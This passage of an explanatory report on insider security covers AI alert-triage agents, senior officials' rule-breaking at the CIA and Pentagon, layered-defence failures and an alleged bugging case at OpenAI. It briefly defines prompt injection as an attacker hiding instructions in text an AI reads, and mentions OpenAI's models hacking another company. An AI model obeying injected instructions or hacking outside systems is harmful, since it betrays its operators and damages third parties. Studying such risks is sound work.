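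They measured the ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random order scores 0.5. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average, and the combined method scored 0.92. In the example with 1,000 false alerts a day, an analyst working down the list would check an average of about 500 false alerts before reaching the real one if the list were in random order, 280 if it were ranked by severity, and 80 if it were ranked by the combined method.

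That is a large saving for very little computing power. But most of the data came from test networks with staged attacks, and the method is designed to find activity that stands out. An insider who makes one unusual transfer from a machine with no other alerts would get a lower score. The analyst would also have to read 80 false alerts attentively on each of the 364 days without a theft.

### Letting AI sort the alerts

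An AI system can be bad at checking alerts even though it does not get bored. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five standard designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, 225 of which were related to the attack. The agents could search the network's records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a person. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

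Some of the agents' mistakes resemble human ones. When a search found nothing, the agents often took this as a sign that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. It is a version of two-person control, and it worked because the second agent was independent of the first.

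By these figures, the system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a little over 1%. If it did equally well in the weight-theft example, it would cut the 1,000 false alerts a day to about 12, nearly the hundredfold reduction. About 1 in 5,000 of the alerts that reached a person would then be real.

That is probably too optimistic, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this test came from two detection rules that no harmless activity had triggered. Anyone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts by escalating those two kinds of alert and dismissing the rest. An insider who copies files he has permission to open will be harder to distinguish from his colleagues.

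People would also still have to check what the AI passed on and notice if it was dismissing the wrong things. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. As the practitioners handed more work to AI, they worried less about false alarms and more that everyone would miss attacks by relying on it too much. Without being asked about it, they also raised the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read.

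The analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied reused at least some of the AI's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%, so they did not simply defer to it. However, managers had chosen them for their experience, and they used the assistant only when they wanted to. Nearly all of their disagreements also favoured doing less. They deleted the action that the AI recommended in 34 cases and never added one. That may have been good judgement, but it means that they were not a second line of defence against attacks that the AI had missed.

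The best argument for AI sorting is that it would make the other remedies practical. If it cut the alerts to a dozen a day, two people could check each one independently, in short sessions, with a realistic fake theft included among them. Analysts would still have to be willing to act on an alert. Few of the people in these experiments had anything to lose by reporting a target, but an analyst may hesitate when the suspicious transfer comes from the head of research.

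## Do senior people follow security rules less?

People who work in security often complain that the boss is the worst offender. The complaint combines three claims. Senior people break security rules more often than others, their subordinates don't enforce the rules against them, and everyone else copies the exceptions they make for themselves. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a director who breaks rules no more often than a clerk is still more dangerous if nobody is willing to stop him.

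### The CIA director's home computers

John Deutch ran the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996. Three days after he left, two technicians went to his house in Maryland to list the government equipment he was keeping, and found classified files on a computer meant for unclassified work. The CIA Inspector General's *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (2000) says a recovery team retrieved 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments from five computers and three memory cards. Some of these files concerned covert action and top-secret intercepts.

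All five computers had modems or were connected to one. Deutch had used them for the internet and online banking, and his family used the one in Maryland. A domestic worker with no recorded security clearance had the code to the house alarm. The recovery team found no clear evidence that anyone had stolen the files. CIA investigators thought a burglar would have been more likely to steal them than a hacker, because an intruder in either of his homes could have copied the drives quickly.

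Deutch knew the rule and the risk. His assistant had told him to keep classified and unclassified work on separate computers, technicians had put coloured labels on the machines, and in June 1996 he testified to the Senate about the danger of attacks on government computers. He told the CIA Inspector General that he deliberately wrote his most sensitive documents on the unclassified machines because CIA officials might get into the classified network at night and read them. Few junior employees have that motive. He also had no classified computer at home. His assistant, who had tried one in his own house, found it slow and difficult and had it removed.

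Becoming CIA director probably did not create Deutch's habit. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US Department of Defense, found that he had routinely done the same thing in his earlier posts at the department, where he kept a daily journal on unprotected computers. It called his conduct "egregious", according to Secrecy News' *Pentagon IG Report Finds Deutch Behavior "Egregious"* (2000). CIA records also showed earlier problems with his handling of classified information, which evidently did not prevent his appointment as director.

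### Attack plans on a private phone

On 15 March 2025, about two hours before American aircraft began striking Houthi forces in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted launch and strike times in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that parts of the message matched, almost word for word, an email marked secret that the operation's commander had sent over a classified network the night before.

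Hegseth declined an interview, but wrote to the inspectors that he had the authority to declassify information and had sent only an unclassified summary. The inspectors agreed that he had this authority, but found that he had broken a rule against sending non-public defence information from a personal phone or over an unapproved app. They also judged that the message could have endangered pilots if it had reached the Houthis. Defense One (2025) reports that his spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration".

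Staff elsewhere in the department have often used unapproved apps because they had nothing better, but Hegseth was at home that day in a secure room with several approved ways to reach other officials.

### An exception for ChatGPT

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive files to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to the extract in ThreatBeat's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version of ChatGPT*, he had requested special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived, while CISA's parent department blocked it for other employees. Four unnamed officials said the files were not classified but included contracting documents marked "for official use only".

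Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to ask whether this was accurate, what he had uploaded and why he had needed an exception. The letter quotes CISA's description of the permission as "short-term and limited". By August the agency had a different acting director (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). It remains unclear whether the uploads went beyond what the permission allowed. If they did not, Gottumukkala may not have broken any rule, and the case is about how senior people get exceptions.

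### Safes at Los Alamos

In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman told of an army captain at Los Alamos, the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, who insisted on a bigger and stronger safe than anyone else had. When a locksmith later had to open it, he tried the manufacturer's default combinations, and one of them worked because the captain had never changed it.

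Feynman then tried the factory combinations on other safes in his building and opened about one in five. If that is right, the captain had a more impressive safe than many of his colleagues but was no more careless than they were. People often retell this as a story about careless officers.

In another of Feynman's stories, he showed a colonel at Oak Ridge that a visitor could work out most of the combination of an open safe, and advised him to have people keep their safes closed while working. The colonel instead told everyone whose office Feynman had visited to change their combination. Feynman enjoyed making officers look foolish and told both stories decades later in a comic memoir, so they are weak evidence of what happened.

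### The violations nobody hears about

Famous cases cannot show that senior people break rules more often, because senior people's violations are much more likely to make the news. Suppose a department has 1,000 senior officials and 100,000 other staff, and 5% of each group break a security rule in a year. That makes 50 senior offenders and 5,000 others. If reporters find out about half of the senior offenders and one in 1,000 of the rest, they will write about 25 senior officials and five others, so five-sixths of the stories will be about a group that makes up about 1% of the offenders.

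The Pentagon's record suggests that something like this is happening. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), released on the same day as the Hegseth report, reviews seven reports from 2021 to 2024 on staff who used unapproved apps. Some began using these apps, and their own laptops and phones, when the pandemic sent them home. An American air force unit in Romania, which was moving military supplies to Ukraine, used personal devices partly because the Air Force had not given it suitable equipment. These reports received far less attention than Hegseth's messages, which the Office of Inspector General called "only one instance of a larger, DoD-wide issue".

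Nobody knows how the department's senior officials compare with the rest of its staff. The inspectors recommended assessing how many people across the department were using unapproved apps, but the officials responsible agreed only to a smaller assessment.

### Surveys of executives and counts of clean hands

Several security companies have surveyed executives about their own behaviour. In 2020 MobileIron, which sold security software for phones, reported that 76% of executives had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year. In 2023 Ivanti, which had since bought MobileIron, put the figure at 49%. Ivanti also reported that leaders were about five times as likely as other office workers to share a password with someone outside the company.

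These surveys are weak evidence. MobileIron asked only 50 executives, so even if they were a random sample, its figure could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low. Both companies also sold products meant to solve the problem they were measuring. And asking to bypass a rule is different from breaking it, because an employee who expects a refusal may break the rule without asking.

Hospitals have better data, because observers can count how often staff clean their hands. Pittet and colleagues (1999) observed more than 2,800 occasions when staff at a Swiss teaching hospital should have cleaned their hands, and staff did so 48% of the time. The odds of failing to do so were nearly three times as high for doctors as for nurses. However, nursing assistants also did worse than nurses, so compliance did not simply fall as rank rose. Doctors and nurses also differ in training and duties,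 not only in rank.

Psychologists have studied whether power itself makes people break rules. Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut off pedestrians and other drivers. Yap and colleagues (2013) reported that people who had just held an expansive, powerful-looking posture were more likely to keep money an experimenter had overpaid them.

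This research has not held up well. An influential experiment with 42 people had found that powerful postures made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and found that the postures made them feel more powerful but did not make them take more risks. Their experiment did not test cheating, but the result casts doubt on the method. Andreoni and colleagues (2021) deliberately delivered envelopes, some containing cash, to the wrong homes in the Netherlands, and rich households returned more of them than poor households. In any case, wealth and posture are weak substitutes for rank at work.

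The claim that senior people break security rules more often is therefore unproven. Each may well commit more violations, because they handle more secrets, travel more and have less time. For example, a senior person who sends 50 sensitive messages a day and mishandles 1% of them makes a mistake every two days. A colleague who sends five a day and mishandles 2% makes one every ten days, despite being twice as careless. For preventing leaks, the number of mistakes matters more than who is careless, and each of the senior person's mistakes may also expose more.

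### Objecting to the director

The evidence on enforcement is stronger because investigators can interview the people around a senior offender to find out what each did. Deutch's case is an especially useful example.

Deutch's staff did object. When he asked to keep his government computers after leaving, his office's head of administration told him that he had "strong reservations". Deutch slammed a desk drawer shut and thanked him. Two CIA lawyers warned that the loan would be improper if Deutch wanted the computers for his personal finances. But the CIA's general counsel, Michael O'Neil, told one of them to help draw up an unpaid consulting contract that would make the loan legal. The lawyers dropped their objections after O'Neil assured them that Deutch would use the computers only for official work. The lawyers later wrote a record of these events. One of them expected an investigation,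 so he sealed the only copy in an envelope and kept it, which he had never done before in his career.

Normal practice would have been to seize the equipment as soon as the technicians found the files. Their superiors told them to copy the files and come back. Deutch kept four memory cards for another six days. The recovery team later found that one card had been reformatted and that 1,083 items had been erased from another. Deutch confirmed that he had gone through the cards to delete personal information. O'Neil then kept the cards for six weeks.

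The CIA's security staff never interviewed Deutch. One of their legal advisers complained in an email that the investigation had been "one in name only", and that the executive director, Nora Slatkin, was a personal friend of Deutch and had used her position to cut it short. Slatkin and O'Neil both denied interfering. The CIA Inspector General concluded that their actions had delayed a prompt and thorough investigation, but also criticised several other people, including Deutch's successor, George Tenet, and the previous inspector general, for not doing more.

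The CIA did not report the matter to the Justice Department until March 1998, 15 months after the discovery. By then Deutch had been out of office for more than a year, so the law no longer allowed an independent prosecutor to take the case. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute him. He kept his security clearances until August 1999, when the CIA (1999) announced that it was suspending them indefinitely.

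In November 1996, a month before the discovery at Deutch's house, the CIA found that another senior official had been writing classified documents on his home computer and an unclassified laptop. He too had used the machines to go online, and his family had access to them.

| | The other senior official | Deutch |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Justice Department | About a month after the discovery | 15 months after the discovery |
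| Penalty from the CIA | Demotion by one grade, 30 working days without pay, a two-year reprimand | None until it suspended his clearances, 32 months after the discovery |
| Briefing for Congress | September 1997 | June 1998 |

The comparison is imperfect because Deutch had already left, so the CIA could not demote him or stop his pay. One of its lawyers also argued that a director, who has the power to declassify information, could not realistically be punished for mishandling it. A colleague replied that some of the files contained Pentagon secrets, which Deutch had no power to declassify. But the CIA could still have reported him promptly or reviewed his clearances. Instead, it renewed his consulting contract twice.

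The other offender was also senior, so rank alone did not prevent enforcement. But Deutch had been at the very top, and friends of his ran the offices that handled his case. According to a news story on the Information Security News mailing list, the CIA later reprimanded or admonished six current and former officials over the investigation and admitted not following its normal procedures.

### Nurses who obeyed and nurses who refused

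In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study in which a man telephoned nurses on 22 hospital wards. He said he was a doctor, gave a name they did not know, and ordered 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient. The researchers had invented the drug, and its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules also prohibited nurses from taking such orders over the phone, but 21 of the 22 nurses began to obey before an observer stopped them.

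The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 of them said they would not give the drug. A company that asks its guards whether they would challenge an executive should expect similarly confident answers.

Rank and Jacobson (1977) tried a more realistic version. The caller gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered too much Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses could consult colleagues as usual. This time, 16 of 18 nurses refused to give the overdose.

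Both samples were small, but the difference between 95% and 11% is far too large to be due to chance. The reason is less clear, because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once and nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors over the intervening decade. Their explanation is that people resist an improper order when they know enough to recognise it and can talk to somebody about it. This is plausible and fits how two-person control is supposed to work.

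It fits Deutch's case less well. His staff knew the rules, discussed them with each other and spoke up, but they could not make the decision. The nurses could refuse by doing nothing, whereas the CIA's security staff had to get the memory cards from a man who outranked them. The caller in Hofling's study and the person who asked for office keys in the Twente experiments were also strangers with no influence over the careers of the people they approached. In the Twente experiments, an appearance of authority made no significant difference. Experiments like these probably understate how hard it is to stop one's own boss.

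### When the boss asks for permission

Senior people often do not need to break a rule, because they can get someone to change it for them. Gottumukkala, who was running CISA, asked the office of its chief information officer for permission to use ChatGPT. Even a conscientious official may find it hard to refuse a request from the head of their agency.

Hegseth's staff faced a similar request when he wanted to use his personal phone from his secure office, where the Pentagon does not allow mobile phones. His communications team left the phone outside and ran a cable from it to a keyboard, mouse and monitor at his desk. Hegseth and the team said that the system was for unofficial messages and complied with the rules. The DoD Office of Inspector General could not confirm this because Hegseth's office had removed the system by late April 2025, about two months after the team installed it.

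The team looked for an arrangement that would satisfy the rule and give their boss what he wanted, and they may have found one. But the people who judged whether it was safe enough worked for him. The rules on exceptions were also unclear. A 2023 memo required final approval from the department's chief information security officer, but the March 2025 version of the messaging policy left this out, and the department has since acknowledged confusion about who could approve what.

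Staff can also grant exceptions that nobody senior demanded. At the White House, employees blamed outsiders for the alarm boxes being silent, but the Secret Service's own units had asked for this.

Of the three explanations, weak enforcement has the strongest support, though the evidence comes from a few well-documented cases and from experiments on a slightly different question. It also suggests having someone outside the boss's chain of command decide on the boss's exceptions and investigate any violations. That is harder to arrange when the boss works for another company, such as a cloud provider whose executives may be able to access an AI developer's weights.

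### How exceptions spread

An exception can spread when the boss approves of it. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspectors found that the director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology office, had regularly used an unauthorised messaging app for official business and had condoned his staff's use of it. Five of his 11 subordinates said there was a perception that people used the app to discuss classified or sensitive information, and four said there was a perception that people used it to avoid public records laws.

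A boss can also make breaking the rule part of the job. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that Hegseth had taken part in several other Signal chats. One, called "Defense Team Huddle", included people from outside the department, and an official said that Hegseth occasionally used it to assign work to his staff. The inspectors could not check this because his office would not let them see the phone. If this is true, his staff had to be on Signal to get those instructions, whether or not they admired him or wanted to imitate him.

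A habit shared by senior and junior staff did not necessarily start with the senior staff. Pentagon staff were using unapproved apps years before Hegseth arrived. Two senior CIA officials put secrets on unclassified computers in the same period, and the CIA Inspector General mentions no sign that either copied the other. Inconvenient official systems could explain both cases. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended easy-to-use approved messaging tools and special training for senior leaders, and the tools may matter more.

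The best evidence of imitation again comes from handwashing. Lankford and colleagues (2003) observed 721 occasions when workers at an American hospital should have cleaned their hands. Workers were much less likely to do so if a peer or someone more senior in the room had not, with an odds ratio of 0.2. For a worker who would otherwise wash half the time, the odds fall from 1 to 0.2, and the chance of washing falls to

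0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 17%.

This is a large effect on real behaviour, but the figure combines leaders and peers, so it does not show that leaders have more influence. Imitation may also not explain all of the effect. If a patient needs urgent help, everyone in the room may skip handwashing for that reason.

In a survey on office security, Hu and colleagues (2012) similarly found that employees who saw top managers taking part in security efforts were more inclined to follow the rules themselves. But the same employees reported on both their managers and themselves, so those who cared about security may have noticed more of what their managers did. The survey also measured what employees intended to do, which can differ greatly from what people actually do, as Hofling's study of nurses showed.

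Leaders' exceptions therefore probably spread, but this hasn't been proven. A company could test it by having executives at randomly chosen sites go through the same bag checks as everyone else, then counting how many other employees at each site try to skip the checks.

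## Theories of why several layers of protection fail together

Sites use several layers of protection so that one will work when another fails, but this helps much less if the layers share a weakness. A director whom nobody likes to challenge can get past the badge gate, the bag search and the two-person rule, because each depends on someone being willing to challenge a colleague. Successive checks also failed at Minot, where four crews in a row did not look inside the missiles.

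### One cause that defeats every layer

If three layers each miss 10% of intruders and fail independently, the share of intruders who get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that on a further 5% of occasions all three fail for one shared reason, such as a power cut, or an operator who has stopped believing any of the alarms. The total becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

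About 50 times as many intruders get through, nearly all of them because of the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the share who get through only to 5.01%, while halving the rate of the shared cause would reduce it to 2.6%.

The extra layer in this example at least does no harm, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding a layer sometimes does harm. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he compared guards to aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others.

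Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, which is far too high for a real one, the chance that a plane with n engines loses all power is

1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

The risk falls from 10% with one engine to 8.2% with two, then rises to 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. A plane with three engines is therefore more dangerous than a plane with one.

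At a guarded site, a guard who works for the thieves is the equivalent of the engine fire. Hiring more guards raises the chance of having at least one. But Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, that a single traitor does not always ruin the defence. Against three attackers, one traitor among five guards is a serious problem, but one among twenty probably isn't.

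### Guards who rely on each other

Unlike engines, guards know that they have colleagues and may leave the work to them, which Sagan called social shirking. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards succeeds with probability e, and the force needs at least one of them to succeed, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

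Bunn showed how much the chance of success depends on the assumed amount of shirking. The table gives this chance under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives, in which each extra guard makes everyone 15% or 5% less effective than before.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | 15% less each time | 5% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
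| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best number of guards is two, and six are useless. Bunn thought this implausible because so many sites employ large guard forces, but he had no public data to show which curve was right. He also gave reasons guards might do better in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force can also spare two people for each critical task.

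The evidence that shirking happens is better than the evidence of how large it is. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe how two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was monitoring Nidal Hasan, an army major who had been emailing a suspected terrorist. Neither was monitoring his messages. In 2009 he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. The White House response team similarly relied on its dog and the bushes. The crews at Minot may also have relied on each other, though their wish to save time explains the skipped checks at least as well.

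### Feeling protected

Sagan's third argument was that people take more risks when they feel protected. For example, after laws required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, more children were poisoned, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

He explained the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 in the same way. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing properly. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, so the second shared the first one's weakness. Its presence had also reassured the people deciding whether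 to launch.

Something similar happened at Y-12, where headquarters cited new technology as one reason to cut patrols. But budgets were also shrinking, so the site might have cut patrols anyway.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three arguments on a computer. When traitors could infiltrate the guard force, adding guards made security worse, and shirking added to the damage. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not that real sites behave this way. It assumes that a site's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as it hires more, which makes trouble almost inevitable.

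### How a broken rule becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger disaster differently, through what she called the normalization of deviance. People break a rule or tolerate a fault, nothing bad happens, and they come to see the breach or fault as normal. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles returned safely, and NASA accepted the damage. Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, says that NASA later did the same with the loose foam that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

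Sagan objected that Vaughan did not explain why nobody demanded more time on the night before the launch. But the two accounts are compatible. Normalization can explain why NASA was still flying with a seal it knew could be damaged, and overconfidence can explain why it launched despite the cold.

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a shortcut has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, the chance of 200 uses without a disaster is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The evidence is even weaker in security, because an unlocked door does no harm until a thief tries it.

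If Vaughan is right, violations should grow gradually, and people should commit them openly because they no longer think of them as violations. Minot fits well, since its crews had replaced placards and cones with a sheet of paper, and some airmen did not think that "verify" meant looking. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear site where staff had propped open a security door on the day American auditors came to photograph it. At another site, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because work on medical isotopes next door set it off that day, so every insider knew which day to choose for a theft.

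The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom fit this theory less well. They locked the door and woke each other for radio checks, so they knew that sleeping was still forbidden. Hidden violations like theirs call for detection, rather than the explanation that staff need when they have forgotten what a rule means.

### Ten mistakes about insiders

Insiders are a particular problem for layered defences because one person may have legitimate access through several layers. Bunn and Sagan write that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They draw on cases from banks, armies and intelligence agencies, as well as nuclear sites, to list ten mistaken assumptions that organisations make.

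| Mistaken assumption | Case or figure against it |
|---|---|
| It won't happen here | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984 |
| Background checks solve the problem | Thieves took the families of two Northern Bank managers hostage in 2004 to make them open the vault |
| Someone will act on warning signs | In a study of computer sabotage, 97% of the insiders had already worried colleagues or supervisors |
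| Insiders don't conspire | Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database |
| One good measure is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested, in about five minutes on average |
| Culture and discontent don't matter | 92% of the computer sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a demotion |
| Insiders can't get round the defences | Robert Hanssen, a Russian spy in the FBI, searched its database for his own name |
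| Staff follow the rules | Some nuclear guards patrolled with unloaded guns |
| Only malicious insiders matter | An army scientist apparently posted anthrax to revive interest in the threat, and five people died |
| Prevention is enough | Before the Fukushima accident, a Japanese prefecture replaced a nuclear accident drill with one for heavy snow, to avoid alarming residents |

The Northern Bank robbery shows how a single cause can defeat two-person control. Opening the vault took two managers, so the robbers coerced both. In one database, guards themselves committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Both examples support Sagan's warning about simply adding people.

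The list is more useful for showing what can go wrong than how often it does, because Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures. For example, saboteurs may be hard to spot despite the 97% figure. If 10% of harmless employees also worry their colleagues, and one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, only about one in 1,000 of the employees who worry their colleagues is a saboteur. A manager who ignored such a sign may have made a reasonable guess.

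Sources also disagree about false alarms at Y-12. Bunn and Sagan write that the new system produced ten times as many as the old one, while the Inspector General's 2015 audit put the increase at nearly 25%.

### Beliefs under the surface

The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) attributes most security lapses to human failings, and most of those to a defective culture, though it gives no figures for either claim. Its model adapts the work of the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who defined culture as the assumptions that a group learns while solving its problems and then teaches to new members as the correct way to think. He divided culture into three layers: assumptions that people rarely discuss, values that leaders profess, and things an observer can see, such as documents, equipment and behaviour.

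The IAEA had already applied Schein's ideas to safety after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The base layer of its security model consists of the beliefs that a credible threat exists and that security is important. The layer above contains principles such as leadership and responsibility. The visible layer has 30 characteristics: 17 concern management systems, eight concern the behaviour of leaders and five concern the behaviour of staff.

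A shared disbelief in the threat could also explain why layers fail together. If nobody at a site believes that thieves will come, the operator dismisses alarms, the maintenance department postpones repairs and the budget office cuts patrols. All of this happened at Y-12. But tight budgets and split contracts could have produced much the same pattern even among people who took the threat seriously.

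Belief in a threat may also not be enough, since Mackworth's warning to be on high alert did not help his watchers.

The IAEA also warns that letting senior people skip burdensome checks may teach everyone else that security is unimportant. The handwashing study, in which workers copied the people around them, makes this plausible.

### Can culture explain too much?

In hindsight, almost any failure looks like the result of bad culture. Bunn and Sagan blame the Y-12 break-in on a breakdown of security culture, yet the government had rated security there highly the year before. A bad culture cannot explain the break-in if the break-in is the main evidence that the culture was bad.

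The IAEA gives two examples of how to interpret a survey. In one, many employees disagree that their organisation clearly values security. In the other, many disagree and many agree. The assessors consider different possible causes but blame poor communication in both cases. Assessors could reach this conclusion about most organisations.

Blaming failures on culture can also excuse managers who did not pay for equipment or staff. A passage in the National Academy of Sciences' *Brazil-U.S. Workshop on Strengthening the Culture of Nuclear Safety and Security* (2015) attributes most security incidents to people and says that systems rarely fail. But it counts badly chosen or neglected sensors as human failures. Sensors may go unmaintained because technicians are careless or because there are too few technicians, and a course on vigilance helps only with carelessness.

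The IAEA counts prompt repairs, limits on overtime and adequate resources as signs of a good security culture, which makes it harder to blame everything on the guards. But "culture" then covers nearly everything a site could do badly, so calling a failure cultural explains less.

### What the surveys measure

The IAEA's self-assessments are meant to make security culture measurable by having sites choose indicators before they collect answers. Employees anonymously rate statements such as "Members of my team show trust in and acceptance of security procedures" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). An average below 4 is red, 4 to 5 is yellow and above 5 is green. Assessors then interview staff, read documents and watch people work, and they can repeat the survey later to look for changes.

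This is better than judging a culture only after a breach, but the scores need careful reading. The IAEA recommends using only positively worded statements, which probably raises the scores because people tend to agree with survey statements. Averages can also hide the people who matter most. If 80% of staff answer 6 and 20% answer 2, the average is 5.2, which is green, although one person in five disagrees. The IAEA therefore tells assessors to look for divided opinions and warns that precise scores could be misleading.

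In 2015 Indonesia's nuclear agency tried security culture self-assessment at three research facilities. *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* (Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues, 2018) reports that 277 employees, about 52% of the total, rated 30 statements, giving an average rating of 5.25. The assessors concluded that leaders needed to do more to motivate staff, and that researchers and administrators needed to hear more about security. The findings are useful, but they describe what employees think, and only 36 respondents were security personnel.

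Research on safety culture also gives reason for caution. A report published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says that the IAEA's safety model has had problems with discriminant validity, meaning that its measures do not clearly separate supposedly different things. *DOE Review Finds Concerns Over Self-Assessments of Safety Culture* (Nartker, 2014) reports that a review of self-assessments at US Energy Department sites found weaknesses that might make them less useful.

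No published study appears to have shown that security culture scores predict breaches. This would be hard to show because breaches are so rare. If 20 low-scoring sites each had a breach once in 50 years on average, and 20 high-scoring sites each had one once in 100 years, researchers would expect four breaches in the first group and two in the second after a decade. That difference could easily be chance. They could learn more by comparing scores with more frequent events, such as late repairs or failures in covert tests.

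Until someone does this, a good score may even be a risk. The IAEA warns that past success and praise from assessors can make a site's staff overconfident. At Y-12, the contractors' self-assessments stayed positive while the cameras were broken.

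## Security incidents at AI companies

The public learns about security inside AI companies mostly from court cases, people who talk to reporters and the companies' own accounts, whereas nuclear sites have had decades of inspections, hearings and published inquiries. The most useful evidence concerns an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, a Google engineer who stole trade secrets, years of staff complaints at OpenAI, and alerts that OpenAI's staff received before its models hacked another company.

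None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of model weights, and the strength of the evidence varies. A jury has convicted the Google engineer, but the OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial. The complaints come from unnamed people, and the account of the alerts comes from the company that received them.

### The recorder in the conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September.

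On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

Much of the public evidence comes from cameras. The U.S. Department of Justice says they showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before staff found the recorder, although he was not authorized to enter the room or attend meetings there. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes hidden-camera footage in which he allegedly checks the device. A still dated 5 October, printed in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, shows a man looking behind the television. Staff had found the recorder five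 days earlier, so someone was apparently monitoring the room to see who would return for it.

Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports instead that the footage from 5 October shows him planting the device. Both accounts could be right, because the Justice Department calls the recorder from September "Recording Device 1", which suggests there was at least one more.

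Prosecutors asked the court in an October memo to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News, the memo says that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he had a one-way ticket there for 12 October. His lawyers said he had bought the ticket more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and that his lawyers said he was weeks away from citizenship.

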